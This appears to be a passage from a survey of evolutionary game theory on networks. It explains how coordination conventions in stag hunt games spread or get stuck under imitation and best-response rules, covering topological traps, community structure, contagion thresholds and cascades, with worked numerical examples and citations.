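Earlier simulations covered the sparse end of this range. The review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), by Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, compares random networks with grids at low degrees. Under unconditional imitation, even these sparse random networks have a marked effect on stag hunts, and the effect grows with the degree. Grids have a greater effect than random networks at degrees 6 and 8, where the grid contains many triangles, but there is no important difference when the grid has no triangles.

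Roca and colleagues found in their earlier paper that random networks have only a weak effect under the replicator rule, which fits Raducha and San Miguel's finding that the boundary does not move. Grids with many triangles promote A in the stag hunt even under that rule. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?*, another 2009 study, likewise concludes that network structure generally favours cooperation in stag hunts, especially when clustering is high.

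A straight border on a grid shows how A advances under imitation. With eight neighbours, an A-player at the border has five partners on A and three on B and earns 5 + 3S. The B-player opposite earns 3T. For S = −0.65 and T = 0.65, a case the review illustrates, the payoffs are 3.05 and 1.95, so the B-player switches and the whole border moves forward one row per round, as the review describes.

With S = −0.9 and T = 0.8, the same border is frozen, because the A-player earns 2.3 and the B-player 2.4. On a grid with four neighbours it would move, since the A-player would earn 3 + S = 2.1 and the B-player 0.8. Extra links help A on a ring but not here, because an agent with eight neighbours still sees only one row into the other block, while three of its links cross the border instead of one. Ille, in *The Dynamics of Norms and Convention under Local Interactions and Imitation*, similarly finds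 that payoff dominance matters most if agents observe and play with the same small group, and that the risk-dominant convention becomes more likely as they play with more agents.

The remaining apparent conflict is over degree. In the review, the effect of random networks on stag hunts grows with the degree, whereas Raducha and San Miguel find that the advantage of A shrinks as agents get more links. The two studies cover different ranges, and Raducha and San Miguel describe their results at low degree as consistent with the review. The likely reason is that on very sparse networks A often cannot spread beyond its protected groups, so a few more links help it by reducing frozen disagreement. Once agents have enough links to coordinate, further links bring the payoffs they see closer to the population averages, which favour B. If so, the better convention would do best on random networks at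 an intermediate degree, probably not far from 8, but neither study has located the degree at which more links stop helping.

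## Bottlenecks and communities in real social networks

In real social networks, some people have far more links than others, and many people belong to groups with few links to the rest of the network. Either feature can stop a convention from spreading, even when a random network with the same number of links would reach agreement.

### An email network and a key-signing network

In *Topological Traps Control Flow on Real Networks*, Roca, Lozano and colleagues (2010) simulated the general game on two real networks. The first links members of the Rovira i Virgili University in Tarragona, Spain, who emailed each other. In *Self-similar community structure in organisations*, Guimerà, Danon and colleagues built this network from three months of email in 2002, leaving out messages to more than 50 recipients and pairs where only one person wrote to the other. Its main connected part has 1,133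 members. The second network links 10,680 users of the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy who signed each other's public keys. A user signs a key to vouch that it belongs to its stated owner, so a link is a sign of trust.

*Mesoscopic Structure Conditions the Emergence of Cooperation on Social Networks* (Lozano, Arenas and Sánchez, 2008) reports almost the same clustering coefficient for the email network (0.25) and the key-signing network (0.26). However, *Identify influential spreaders in complex networks, the role of neighborhood* (2015) gives a mean degree (links per node) of 9.6 for the email network and 4.6 for the key-signing network, where degrees are also much more unequal.

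In the simulations, half the agents started with A, and all agents updated together for 10,000 rounds. Each combination of S and T had 100 runs. On the email network, the two conventions coexisted only in a very small range of stag hunts. On the key-signing network, they coexisted over a wide range, and the share of A-players fell gradually as the payoffs became less favourable to A. Both unconditional imitation and the replicator rule produced this pattern.

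Roca and colleagues checked that the gradual fall did not come from averaging over runs. All runs with the same payoffs ended with a similar mixture of the two conventions, and longer runs did not change the mixture.

The email result applies to games in which one convention is better than the other. If the two conventions were equally good, imitators on this network might fail to agree on one, because the network's mean degree is close to the critical degree for imitation on random networks.

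### Rewiring the key-signing network

The two networks differ in size, mean degree and much else, so comparing them cannot show what causes the coexistence. Roca and colleagues therefore rewired the key-signing network in several ways, each time keeping some of its properties. They ran most of these tests on stag hunts with S = −T, where A is risk-dominant for T below 0.5 and B for T above 0.5.

| Rewiring | Coexistence afterwards |
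|---|---|
| Keeps only each agent's degree | Disappears |
| Also keeps how often agents of any two degrees are linked | Only in a narrow range around T = 0.6 |
| Also keeps the pattern of degrees among three connected agents | Practically unchanged |
| Keeps the two-agent pattern, but moves only links of agents with degree 7 or less | Mostly disappears |
| Moves only links of agents who have a neighbour with a higher degree | Disappears |
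| Moves only links of agents who have no such neighbour | Slightly reduced |
| Keeps the two-agent pattern and the number of triangles | Disappears |

The most informative test keeps only the degrees. Every agent has as many links as before, so neither the low mean degree nor the inequality of degrees is enough to produce the coexistence, which must depend on who is linked to whom.

The test that keeps the three-agent pattern allows so few changes that the network was almost identical to the original after more than 10,000 rewiring attempts. The survival of coexistence in that test is therefore unsurprising and less informative than it looks. The tests do show that keeping the two-agent pattern is not enough to preserve coexistence.

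Agents with degree 7 or less make up more than 80% of the population but hold less than half of all link ends. Most of the obstacles therefore involve agents with few links. The two tests that separate agents by their neighbours' degrees suggest that the obstacles lie in links between poorly and well connected agents. But the two tests are hard to compare directly, because agents with no better-connected neighbour are probably a small minority, and rewiring them changes less of the network.

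Roca and colleagues conclude from the last test that clustering is irrelevant to the coexistence, although it does shift the value of T at which the winner changes. But the rewiring in that test preserved only the total number of triangles and removed many of those around agents with few links, so those triangles could still matter.

### How the better convention gets stuck

Suppose a single link joins an A-player of degree k, whose other neighbours all play A, to a B-player whose other neighbours all play B. The A-player earns k − 1 + S and the B-player earns T. Under either copying rule, the B-player can switch only if the A-player earns more, which requires

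k > T − S + 1.

In the stag hunt square, the right-hand side lies between 1 and 3. An A-player with three or more links can therefore always pass A across such a link. An A-player with two links can do so only if A is risk-dominant, and one with a single link never can.

This means that A can sometimes spread across a link in only one direction. With S = −0.6 and T = 0.6, the A-player needs a degree above 2.2 to pass A on. A can therefore spread from an agent with ten links to a neighbour with two, but not in the opposite direction.

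The same calculation shows where A stops on a branch, which is a part of the network that leads away from the rest and ends without rejoining it. Suppose a well-connected A-player, whom nothing will persuade to switch, is linked to a connecting agent, who in turn is linked to a B-player further out. The connecting agent copies the successful A-player and then earns 1 + S. The B-player beyond it earns T, so A moves on only if

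T < 1 + S.

If the branch forks, the connecting agent has two B-playing neighbours beyond it and earns only 1 + 2S. Each of them still earns T, so A now needs

T < 1 + 2S.

With S = −0.4 and T = 0.4, the connecting agent earns 0.6 on a simple branch and 0.2 at a fork. The B-players earn 0.4 in both cases, so A spreads along the simple branch but stops at the fork. Roca and colleagues call such arrangements topological traps. *Anomalous lifetime distributions and topological traps in ordering dynamics* (Castelló, Toivonen and colleagues, 2007) had already used the term for weakly linked communities.

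A connecting agent with m B-players beyond it passes A on if T < 1 + mS. When S = −T, this becomes T < 1/(m + 1).

| B-players beyond the connecting agent | A passes if | A passes when S = −T if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T < 1 + S | T < 0.50 |
| 2 | T < 1 + 2S | T < 0.33 |
| 3 | T < 1 + 3S | T < 0.25 |
| 4 | T < 1 + 4S | T < 0.20 |

A large network contains many such arrangements. As T rises, A gets stuck in more of them, which is how Roca and colleagues explain the gradual transition on the key-signing network.

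The forks also suggest why keeping the two-agent pattern isn't enough to preserve the coexistence. When an agent of degree 3 has two neighbours with no other links, and both play B, they form a fork that A gets past only if T < 1 + 2S. Rewiring that keeps the two-agent pattern preserves the number of links between agents of degree 3 and agents of degree 1, but it can leave few agents of degree 3 with two such neighbours. An A-playing agent with two neighbours playing A and one playing B earns 2 + S, which is more than T in every stag hunt in the square, so A gets past.

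An agent of degree 2 linked to an agent of degree 1 forms a simple branch, and this rewiring keeps all such links. These branches block A when T is above 0.5, which may partly explain why some coexistence remains around T = 0.6.

The traps differ slightly under the two copying rules. Under imitation, the connecting agent always copies its successful neighbour, and all strategies freeze. Under the replicator rule, the connecting agent may copy a B-player who earns more than it does and later return to A. The B-players beyond it still never switch, because they never see an A-player who earns more than they do.

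Roca and colleagues note that best response produces coexistence for similar payoffs. This happens because a best responder in the connecting position makes the same comparison. It would earn 1 + mS by playing A and T by playing B, so it chooses A only if T < 1 + mS. Otherwise, the connecting agent keeps playing B, and A stops spreading one agent earlier than under imitation.

### A second way in

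A trap matters only if A cannot spread to the agents behind it by another route. Suppose S = −0.3, T = 0.3 and five B-players are all linked to each other. One of them is also linked to a successful A-player outside the group and copies it. This agent then earns 1 + 4S = −0.2, while the other four earn 0.3 each, so they do not copy it and A stops spreading. The same formula applies to a fork with four B-players beyond it, because links between B-players pay nothing.

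Now suppose one additional link gives another member of the group a successful A-playing neighbour outside. Both members with such neighbours switch to A, and each then earns 2 + 3S = 1.1. The remaining three earn only 2T = 0.6 each, so they switch too.

Under best response, the group would not switch to A even with both links. Each of the two agents has one A-player among its five partners, or 20%, and in this game A is the better choice only when more than 30% of an agent's partners play it.

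Roca and colleagues measured how common single routes are by counting the agents who belong to no group in which every member has at least two links to other members. These agents sit on branches and have only one route to the rest of the network. They are far more common in the key-signing network than in the email network.

Simulations on artificial networks of 10,000 agents support the explanation. Roca and colleagues used Barabási–Albert networks, which grow by adding agents who tend to link to those who already have many links. If each new agent brings one link, the mean degree is 2 and there is only one path between any two agents. The two conventions coexisted on these networks over a wide range of payoffs. If each new agent brings two or four links, the mean degree is 4 or 8 and no agent sits at a dead end. Coexistence did not last on these networks, even though degrees were still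 very unequal.

### Communities that keep their own convention

Coexistence does not require dead ends. Tomassini and Pestelacci (2010), in *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks*, simulated best response on networks of about 1,000 agents with a mean degree near 6. Agents updated one at a time and kept their actions in a tie. The networks were of four types:

- Erdős–Rényi graphs
- Barabási–Albert networks
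- a network of 1,024 researchers in genetic programming, a field of computer science, who had written papers together
- artificial social networks, in which new agents link to randomly chosen agents and to some of those agents' neighbours, which creates many triangles and communities

When both conventions had equal payoffs, runs on the Barabási–Albert networks often ended with everyone using the same convention. On the co-authorship network and the artificial social networks, both conventions always remained in use. The final share of A-players was close to one half on average but differed greatly between communities.

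A community can keep its convention because most of its members' links are to each other. If nearly everyone in the community plays B, most members have a B-playing majority among their neighbours, whatever people outside the community play. Stephen Morris proved a related result for infinite populations, using a measure of how cohesive a group is.

Tomassini and Pestelacci measured community strength by modularity, the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected if links were random and each agent kept its degree. Modularity was about 0.3 for a Barabási–Albert network and 0.6 for an artificial social network.

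In a network of ten equally large communities whose members all have the same number of links, about 10% of links would fall inside a community if they were random. A modularity of 0.6 then means that 70% of links fall inside one, and a modularity of 0.3 means that 40% do. An agent with six links has on average 4.2 of them inside its community at a modularity of 0.6, enough for a majority, but only 2.4 at 0.3.

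Communities can even preserve a convention with a lower payoff. In one set of simulations, two players who both chose A earned 0.55 each, two who both chose B earned 0.45 each, and players who failed to match earned nothing, so A was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. In the examples that Tomassini and Pestelacci show, about 16% of the agents on the co-authorship network and 17% on an artificial social network still played B, mostly in a few communities.

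With these payoffs, A is the best response if more than 45% of an agent's neighbours play it. For an agent with ten or fewer neighbours, this only means that A wins ties. An agent with seven neighbours still needs four on A, since three would be only 43%. A minority can be enough only for agents with at least eleven neighbours. An agent with exactly eleven chooses A if five of those neighbours play it. The higher payoff therefore does little to convert a community in which each member has a clear majority of neighbours playing B.

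The advantage A needs before B disappears is less certain. Tomassini and Pestelacci write that B survives in sizeable numbers up to a payoff difference of 0.02, but the difference in the examples above is 0.1.

### What a few mistakes change

In other runs, agents made a mistake in 2% of their decisions. A then took over at smaller payoff differences, even if nobody played it at the start. A tiny advantage was enough on the two kinds of social network, where the communities that had protected B now seemed to help A.

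For example, suppose six agents are all linked to each other, and each also has one partner outside the group. If the group plays B and the outside partners play A, two mistakes can be enough to convert the group to A, because each of the other four members then has three of its six partners playing A, and A wins ties. If the group plays A and the outside partners play B, two mistakes again produce a tie, which A wins, so converting the group to B takes three.

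With a 2% mistake rate, exactly two simultaneous mistakes among the six agents are about 37 times as likely as exactly three, so the group is much more likely to move from B to A than back. The size of A's advantage hardly matters, because any advantage breaks ties. A small community also needs only a few simultaneous mistakes to switch conventions, whereas a convention needs many to win over a large, well-mixed population at once.

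Mistakes had a similar effect on stag hunts. Without them, many runs on the artificial social networks ended with both conventions in use, and the change of winner around T = S + 1 was gradual. Adding mistakes made the change sharp again, and most runs ended with nearly everyone on one convention.

### Dead ends and dense groups compared

A branch and a dense group stop a convention from spreading for different reasons. On a branch, the agent who could pass A on has too few A-playing partners to earn much. Members of a dense group have plenty of links, but too many of them are to each other. Adding links inside the group makes it harder to convert, but adding links to A-players outside can let A spread in either case.

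Toivonen, Castelló and colleagues (2008), in *Broad lifetime distributions for ordering dynamics in complex networks*, separated the two in a related model of language use. Agents use option A, option B or both, and must use both for a time before they change from one to the other. They respond to how many of their neighbours use each option, not to earnings.

On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 100,000 agents and a mean degree of 5, a tiny minority sometimes held out for a very long time, mainly on branches. When Toivonen and colleagues removed the branches by repeatedly deleting agents with only one link, these delays disappeared. The delays also did not occur at a mean degree of 10.

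They also built networks out of cliques, groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else. The last holdouts were whole cliques with few outside links. In separate tests on single cliques surrounded by nodes using the other option, the time to convert a clique rose rapidly with the ratio of inside to outside links. Unlike the frozen states of imitation and best response, these holdouts eventually switched, so they only delayed agreement.

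Whether a community acts as a trap also depends on the rule. Castelló and colleagues compared the voter rule with this model, in which agents can use both options, on artificial social networks. Under the voter rule, whole communities changed their option rather quickly, and the average time to agreement was about the same as on rewired networks without communities. When agents could use both options, poorly linked communities kept their option for a long time.

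The key-signing network has both kinds of obstacle. Lozano and colleagues found that its communities have few links to each other and that many are centred on a local hub, a member with far more links than the rest. In the email network, links are spread more evenly within communities, and the communities have many links to each other. Swapping links at random in the rewiring tests breaks up communities as well as branches, so the tests show that the arrangement of links causes the coexistence, but not how much each kind of obstacle contributes.

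Some evidence suggests that communities alone can preserve both actions under imitation, but it comes from the prisoner's dilemma. Lozano and colleagues simulated unconditional imitation on artificial networks of 10,000 agents in 75 communities. When the communities had local hubs and few links to each other, the share of cooperators stayed close to its starting value of 50%, regardless of the payoff from defecting. Members of such a community tend to copy the hub, which makes it hard for an action to enter from outside. In a stag hunt, a hub could protect A in the same way, but it could not protect B as well, because a B-player earns nothing from other B-players.

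### Why mean degree is not enough

Mean degree alone does not explain why the email and key-signing networks differ in coexistence, although the one with more links per agent has less of it. Rewiring the key-signing network eliminates coexistence without changing the mean degree. The Barabási–Albert networks with mean degree 4 also reach agreement, even though they have slightly fewer links per agent than the key-signing network.

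Similarly, Tomassini and Pestelacci's networks all have a mean degree of about 6, but only those with strong communities always kept both conventions when the two had equal payoffs. A critical degree is useful for random networks because their links follow no other pattern. In a real network, the same mean degree can come from evenly spread links or from dense groups with a few links between them.

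Buskens and Snijders (2015), in *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, tested the effect of several network properties at once. They simulated best response on 112,614 connected networks of 2 to 25 agents, using payoffs for which B is risk-dominant. The properties included density, the share of possible links that exist (proportional to mean degree for a given population size), and segmentation, which they define as the share of unlinked pairs at least three steps apart.

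Segmentation was by far the best predictor of lasting coexistence. In games where A is the best response only if the share of neighbours choosing it exceeds a threshold between 50% and 60%, increasing segmentation from 0 to 1 raised the estimated probability of coexistence by 32 percentage points. The same increase in density lowered it by less than 4 points. After accounting for the other properties, Buskens and Snijders conclude that density has hardly any effect on coexistence.

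These networks are small, and only 2.3% of runs ended in coexistence. Segmentation also had little effect once the threshold reached two thirds, because B then took over almost everywhere.

### Other real networks

*Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (Jackson and Storms, 2017) examines which divisions between two conventions, A and B, a network can sustain under best response, rather than simulating how a population reaches them. In such a division, one group plays A, everyone else plays B, and no agent wants to switch. If agents play A when at least a share q of their neighbours do, every member of the group must have at least a share q of its neighbours inside the group, and everyone outside must have less than q of their neighbours in it. Two agents belong to the same behavioural community if they act alike in every such division.

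Using data on friendships at an American high school, they compared these behavioural communities with those found by a standard modularity-based method. When q was close to one half, the behavioural communities lay inside the standard ones and split two of them. Two conventions can therefore coexist within what looks like a single community, because each agent responds to its own neighbours and not to the average density of links in its group.

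With q = 1/4, the behavioural communities extended across the standard ones. If any one standard community played A, agents at its edges would have enough A-playing neighbours for A to spread to other communities. Whether A stays within a community therefore depends on the payoffs as well as the links.

In a network of social and financial relationships in an Indian village, the divisions at thresholds close to one half partly followed subcaste. But when Jackson and Storms required a division to hold over a range of thresholds and widened that range by more than 1/20, the main connected part of the village became a single behavioural community. Small differences in how readily villagers adopt A could therefore make such a division break down.

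Jackson and Storms also compared the model with data on smoking among 1,221 high school students. The best-fitting rule was that students smoke if at least 55% of their friends do. It was wrong for 438 students (36%), compared with 486 for a rule based on having at least two friends who smoke and 600 for predicting that everyone smokes. The better fit of the percentage rule is consistent with the assumption that people respond to the share of their neighbours who use a convention. But it is weak evidence of influence between friends, because smokers may choose other smokers as friends.

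## The spread of a new convention from a small group

In most of the simulations so far, agents chose their starting actions by coin toss. In this section, nearly everyone already follows one convention when a few agents begin to follow another.

Morris's *Contagion* (2000) studies this situation for agents who use best response. The population is infinite, but each agent has a limited number of neighbours. A finite group, which could have formed through rare mistakes, starts with the new action, and everyone else starts with the old one. An agent adopts the new action when at least a share q of its neighbours play it.

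The payoffs determine q. If A is the new action, q is the threshold S/(S + T − 1) derived earlier, and if B is, q is 1 minus that threshold. In the stag hunt with S = −0.9 and T = 0.8, 82% of an agent's neighbours must play A before the agent adopts it, compared with only 18% for B. The new action is risk-dominant exactly when q is below one half.

### The contagion threshold

The contagion threshold of a network is the largest q at which some finite group can spread the new action to everyone.

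Suppose two adjacent agents on a chain start with the new action. The agent on either side of the pair has one adopter among its two neighbours. If q is at most 1/2, it adopts, because agents in Morris's model choose the new action when tied. The next agent on each side then adopts, and so on without end. If q is above 1/2, an agent needs two adopting neighbours, and the agent just beyond the outermost adopter has only one, so the action does not spread. The contagion threshold of the chain is therefore 1/2.

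On a square grid where each agent has four neighbours, some horizontal line lies above the whole starting group. Every agent above that line has at least three neighbours who are also above it, so the first of these agents to adopt would have at most one adopting neighbour, or 25%. If q is above 1/4, this is not enough, and the new action never crosses the line. If q is at most 1/4, one adopting neighbour is enough and the action spreads along every link, so the threshold is 1/4.

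The number of links per agent does not determine the threshold. The table gives Morris's values for a line, a grid and a tree in which an agent has one neighbour above it and the rest below.

| Neighbours per agent | Line | Grid | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |

On a line, neighbours share many of their own neighbours, so half of the border agent's neighbours have always adopted. On a tree, the agents just below a new adopter have no other neighbours who have adopted. Random networks with few triangles look like trees around each agent, so a convention can spread from a small group through a large random regular graph of degree 8 only if q is at most about 1/8.

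No network has a threshold above one half. Suppose q is above 1/2 and adopters never go back, which can only help the new action spread. Let agents adopt one at a time. A link is active if it joins an adopter to a non-adopter. When an agent adopts, its links to adopters stop being active and its links to non-adopters become active. It has more adopters than non-adopters among its neighbours, so the number of active links falls by at least one. A finite group starts with finitely many active links, so only finitely many agents can adopt. On the four-neighbour grid, for example, ten starting agents have at most 40 active links. Each adoption requires at least three adopting neighbours and lowers the number of active links by at least two, so at most 20 more agents adopt.

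Under best response, then, only a risk-dominant action can spread from a finite group to an infinite population, so a better but riskier convention cannot spread this way on any network. In the pure game the two actions are equally risky, and the new one can spread only if indifferent agents switch to it.

### Groups that block the spread

Morris measures how closed a group is by the share of each member's neighbours who are also in the group. The group is p-cohesive if this share is at least p for every member.

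A group keeps the old action forever if all its members start with it and each has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside the group. A member adopts the new action only if at least a share q of its neighbours have already adopted it. For the first member to adopt, those neighbours would all have to be outside the group, but less than a share q of its neighbours are outside. The communities that kept their own convention in the simulations of Tomassini and Pestelacci are groups of this kind.

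The converse also holds if adopters never go back. When the spread stops, adopters make up less than a share q of each remaining agent's neighbours, so the remaining agents form a blocking group. A starting group therefore wins over everyone exactly when it includes at least one member of every blocking group. *Minimum Contagious Sets in Trees with Degree-Proportional Thresholds* (Choi and McDevitt, 2026) uses this fact to calculate how many starters a finite tree needs.

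One example is a tree with ten levels in which every agent above the bottom level has two neighbours below it, 1,023 agents in all. If q is at most 1/3, one starter is enough, because no agent has more than three neighbours. If q is slightly above 1/3, the tree needs 256 starters. Each agent on the second-lowest level has two of its three neighbours on the bottom level, and those two have no other links. The agent and the two below it form a blocking group, and the tree contains 256 such groups with no members in common.

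Across all trees with 1,000 agents, the number of starters needed at q = 0.4 ranges from 1 to 333, and Choi and McDevitt prove that every number in between occurs. All these trees have 999 links, so they have the same mean degree, and it cannot be used to predict how many starters a tree needs.

Opolot's *Contagion, network cohesion and long run stability in evolutionary games* gives a condition for finite networks in general, based on the highest cohesion of any group in the network. If q is no more than 1 minus this highest cohesion, the new action spreads from every starting group whose members have at least half of their neighbours inside it. The condition is demanding because it covers every such group, and a particular group may spread the action even where others fail.

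Blocking groups also allow two conventions to coexist, as in the divisions that Jackson and Storms examined. In *Awareness in collective decision-making*, matching on the better convention gives a payoff of 1 + α, and matching on the other gives 1. With α = 0.5, the better convention can persist in groups that keep at least 40% of their links inside, while the other requires at least 60%. On the four-neighbour grid, Morris's results imply that the conventions can coexist for any q from 1/4 to 3/4.

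### What imitators respond to

A best responder's choice depends only on how many of its neighbours play each action, while an imitator's depends on what those neighbours earn, and so on whom they play with. The two rules can therefore give opposite results from the same start, even when A is better and safer. The next two examples use a stag hunt with S = −0.4 and T = 0.4, where q is 0.4 for A.

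In the first network, agents 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, and agents 4 and 5 form a tail attached to agent 3. Agents 1 and 2 start with A.

| Agent | Neighbours | Action | Payoff | Payoff with the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 4 | B | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 3, 5 | B | 0 | −0.8 |
| 5 | 4 | B | 0 | −0.4 |

Under best response, only agent 3 gains by switching, so it adopts A. Agent 4 can then earn 0.6 with A and 0.4 with B, so it adopts A too. Agent 5 can then earn 1 with A and 0.4 with B, so it also switches, and everyone ends up on A. The two starters would convert a tail of any length.

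Under imitation, agent 3 keeps playing B because it earns more than anyone it can see. Agents 1 and 2 see that agent 3 earns more than they do, so whichever moves first copies B. The other then has only B-playing partners and earns −0.8, so it copies B too. Everyone ends up playing B and earns 0. Agent 3 earned 0.8 only because two of its partners played A, so it lost this income when they copied it.

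In the second network, agent 1 is linked to agents 2, 3, 4 and 5, and agents 4, 5 and 6 are all linked to each other. Agents 1, 2 and 3 start with A.

| Agent | Neighbours | Action | Payoff | Payoff with the other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | A | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | A | 1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1 | A | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1, 5, 6 | B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 6 | B | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 4, 5 | B | 0 | −0.8 |

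Under best response, no agent gains by switching. Agents 4, 5 and 6 form a blocking group because each has at least two thirds of its neighbours inside the group, and any share above 60% is enough to block the new convention.

Under imitation, agents 4 and 5 would both copy agent 1, which earns 1.2. If agent 4 switches first, its own payoff falls to 0.2, but it stays with A because agent 1 now earns 2.6. Agent 5 now earns 0.8, less than agent 1, so it switches too. Agents 4 and 5 then earn 1.6 each while agent 6 earns 0.8, so agent 6 switches and everyone plays A. The result is the same if agent 5 switches first.

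Agent 4's switch raises the number of active links from two to three. Such an increase cannot happen under best response when q is above one half, so the proof that thresholds never exceed one half does not apply to imitation. On the ring with two neighbours on either side, for example, A still spread among imitators when q was 82%.

The proof about blocking groups also depends on best response. Gaining a neighbour who has adopted never makes a best responder less willing to adopt, but it can deter an imitator. In the game with S = −0.4 and T = 0.4, consider a B-player on a chain with one neighbour in a long block of A-players and the other playing B. It earns 0.4, sees an A-player earning 0.6 and switches. If the other neighbour instead belongs to a second block of A-players, the B-player earns 0.8 and keeps playing B.

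In *Contagion and efficiency*, Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer (2008) studied imitation among agents who play only with their neighbours but can also observe some agents further away. They found that if interactions are not too global and information travels far enough, only the efficient action can spread from a small group to everyone. In the stag hunt with S = −0.9 and T = 0.8, this means that only A can spread from a small group under imitation, whereas only B can under best response.

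### A small group and an even mix

A small group may be unable to replace an established convention even in a population that often reaches agreement from an even split. The clearest example is the pure game, in which 1,000 imitators on a random regular graph of degree 40 often reach full agreement when they choose their first actions by coin toss. But if everyone except a small group already plays B, the network contains many protected groups of B-players, so the small group cannot win over the whole population.

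On a complete graph, imitators even eliminate the small group, because the majority always earns more.

Raducha and San Miguel found that, under best response, the risk-dominant convention wins on random regular graphs of degree 8 when each convention starts with half the agents. But a small group cannot introduce the risk-dominant convention to a large population on such a graph if q is 0.4 for that convention, because almost every agent the group could reach would have only one adopter among its eight neighbours.

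On the four-neighbour grid at q = 0.4, a finite group fails to spread the new action to everyone too, because q is above the contagion threshold of 1/4. Morris also considers the case where each agent independently starts with the new action with some fixed probability, however small. Drawing on a result by Lee and Valentinyi, he suggests that the risk-dominant action would then take over an infinite grid.

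Separate groups of adopters can spread a convention together when neither could do so alone. At q = 0.4, an agent on this grid adopts if at least two of its four neighbours have. A 2 by 2 block of adopters persists because each member has two adopting neighbours. A larger rectangle also persists but cannot grow alone, since an agent just outside it has only one adopting neighbour. If a 2 by 2 block touches one side of the rectangle, an agent next to both has one adopting neighbour in each, so it adopts. The agent next to it then adopts, and so on along the side until the rectangle has gained a whole row.

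A larger rectangle is more likely to touch such blocks. If each agent's starting action is chosen by coin toss, four agents in a square all start with the new action with probability 1/16. The row of agents just outside a side 100 agents long belongs to 50 separate squares, so the chance that none of these squares is a block of adopters is about 4%. *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* likewise finds that best response on grids can produce either more or less cooperation than in a well-mixed population, depending on how the agents start.

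Under best response, a new action that can spread from a finite group will also spread from a random start if the network is infinite and looks the same in infinitely many places. The random start is certain to contain a copy of that group, and extra adopters never hinder the spread. Under imitation, extra adopters can hinder it, so this argument fails. The argument can also fail in a finite population, because a random start may contain no group that can spread the action, as on the ring of 1,000 agents with eight neighbours on either side.

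The order in which agents move can also affect how many end up adopting the new action. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, shows how to find the range of outcomes that best response can reach from any starting state, if ties never occur. If only agents who want to drop the new action move until none are left, and then only agents who want to adopt it move until none are left, they reach the equilibrium with the fewest adopters of any reachable from that state. Reversing the two steps gives the one with the most.

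In one of Neary's examples, the threshold is 60% and five agents form a chain, with a sixth attached to the middle one. Suppose one end agent and the sixth agent play the old action and the other four play the new one. If the two playing the old action move first, both adopt and everyone plays the new action. But if the agent next to that end agent moves first, only one of its two neighbours plays the new action, so it goes back to the old one. The middle agent then has only one adopter among its three neighbours and can go back too. The remaining two can then do the same.

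Suppose a small group adopts a new action in a population that uses the old one, and more than a share q of each member's neighbours are also in the group. No member wants to return to the old action, so the step in which agents drop the new action changes nothing. Both procedures therefore lead to the same equilibrium, and Neary's theorem implies that the order of moves cannot change the outcome, which is not guaranteed when the population starts with an even mix of the two actions.

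### Why too many links can stop a cascade

Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, studied the smallest possible starting group, a single agent chosen at random. Agents adopt once a fixed share of their neighbours have adopted, as in Morris's model, and never switch back. In his main example, this share is 18%, almost the same as the threshold for B in a population of A-players when S = −0.9 and T = 0.8.

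An agent with a threshold of 18% and at most five neighbours adopts as soon as one of them does, because one neighbour out of five is 20%, while one out of six is only 17%. Watts calls such agents vulnerable. A single starter can set off a large cascade only if vulnerable agents are connected to each other throughout the network.

On an Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree z, an agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has on average z further links. At this early stage, it passes the new action on only if it has at most four further links. Each link that carries the action therefore leads on average to z × P further links that also carry it, where P is the probability that a Poisson variable with mean z is at most 3. The cascade can grow if z × P is above 1.

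| Mean degree | Further links per link |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.71 |
| 3 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 1.73 |
| 5 | 1.33 |
| 6 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 0.34 |

The product is above 1 for mean degrees between just over 1 and about 5.8, a range Watts calls the cascade window. In his simulations with 10,000 agents, large cascades occurred at mean degrees from about 1 to 6. Below the window, the network consists of small separate pieces. Above it, most agents have too many neighbours for one adopter to persuade them.

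Just below the upper limit on mean degree, cascades are very rare but enormous. At a mean degree of 6.14, only one trial in 1,000 produced a large cascade, and it reached practically the whole network. Once the vulnerable agents have adopted, agents with more links have several adopting neighbours at once, so they adopt too. Hundreds of single adopters can therefore fail to start a large cascade before one that looks no different succeeds.

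Unequal thresholds widen the range of conditions under which a new convention can spread from a small group, whereas more unequal numbers of links narrow it. An agent with a low threshold can have many links and pass the convention on to many others, but an agent that is easily swayed because it has few links can pass it on to only a few.

Watts's upper limit is consistent with the finding that more links help a population agree, because the two results start from different shares of adopters. With eight neighbours and a threshold of 18%, an agent needs two adopting neighbours. If half the population starts with the new action, about 96% of agents have at least two, so nearly everyone adopts in the first round. With 32 neighbours, an agent needs six adopting neighbours, and more than 99.9% have them. But when the action starts with a single agent, even eight links per agent almost always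 stop the spread.

More links make an agent's neighbourhood resemble the whole population. This helps agents in an evenly mixed population follow the same small lead or choose the same safer action, but where a convention is already established, almost everyone an agent sees still follows it.

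## Learning with rare mistakes

A small group with a new convention may arise through error. People experiment, misjudge a situation or arrive without knowing the local custom. Economists add such errors to the copying and best-response rules. Each time an agent reconsiders, it follows its rule with probability 1 − ε and plays the other action with a small probability ε.

No state is then final, because enough mistakes in the right places can lead from any state to any other. Over a very long run, the population spends some share of its time in each state. A state is stochastically stable if this share does not go to zero as ε goes to zero.

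### How mistakes unfreeze a ring

In the pure game on a ring with two neighbours per agent, imitators freeze in blocks of A-players and B-players. If a B-player at a border plays A by mistake, it gets a payoff of 1 from its A-playing neighbour. Its B-playing neighbour has no higher payoff, so it keeps playing A and the border moves one place. Further single mistakes move the borders back and forth until blocks disappear.

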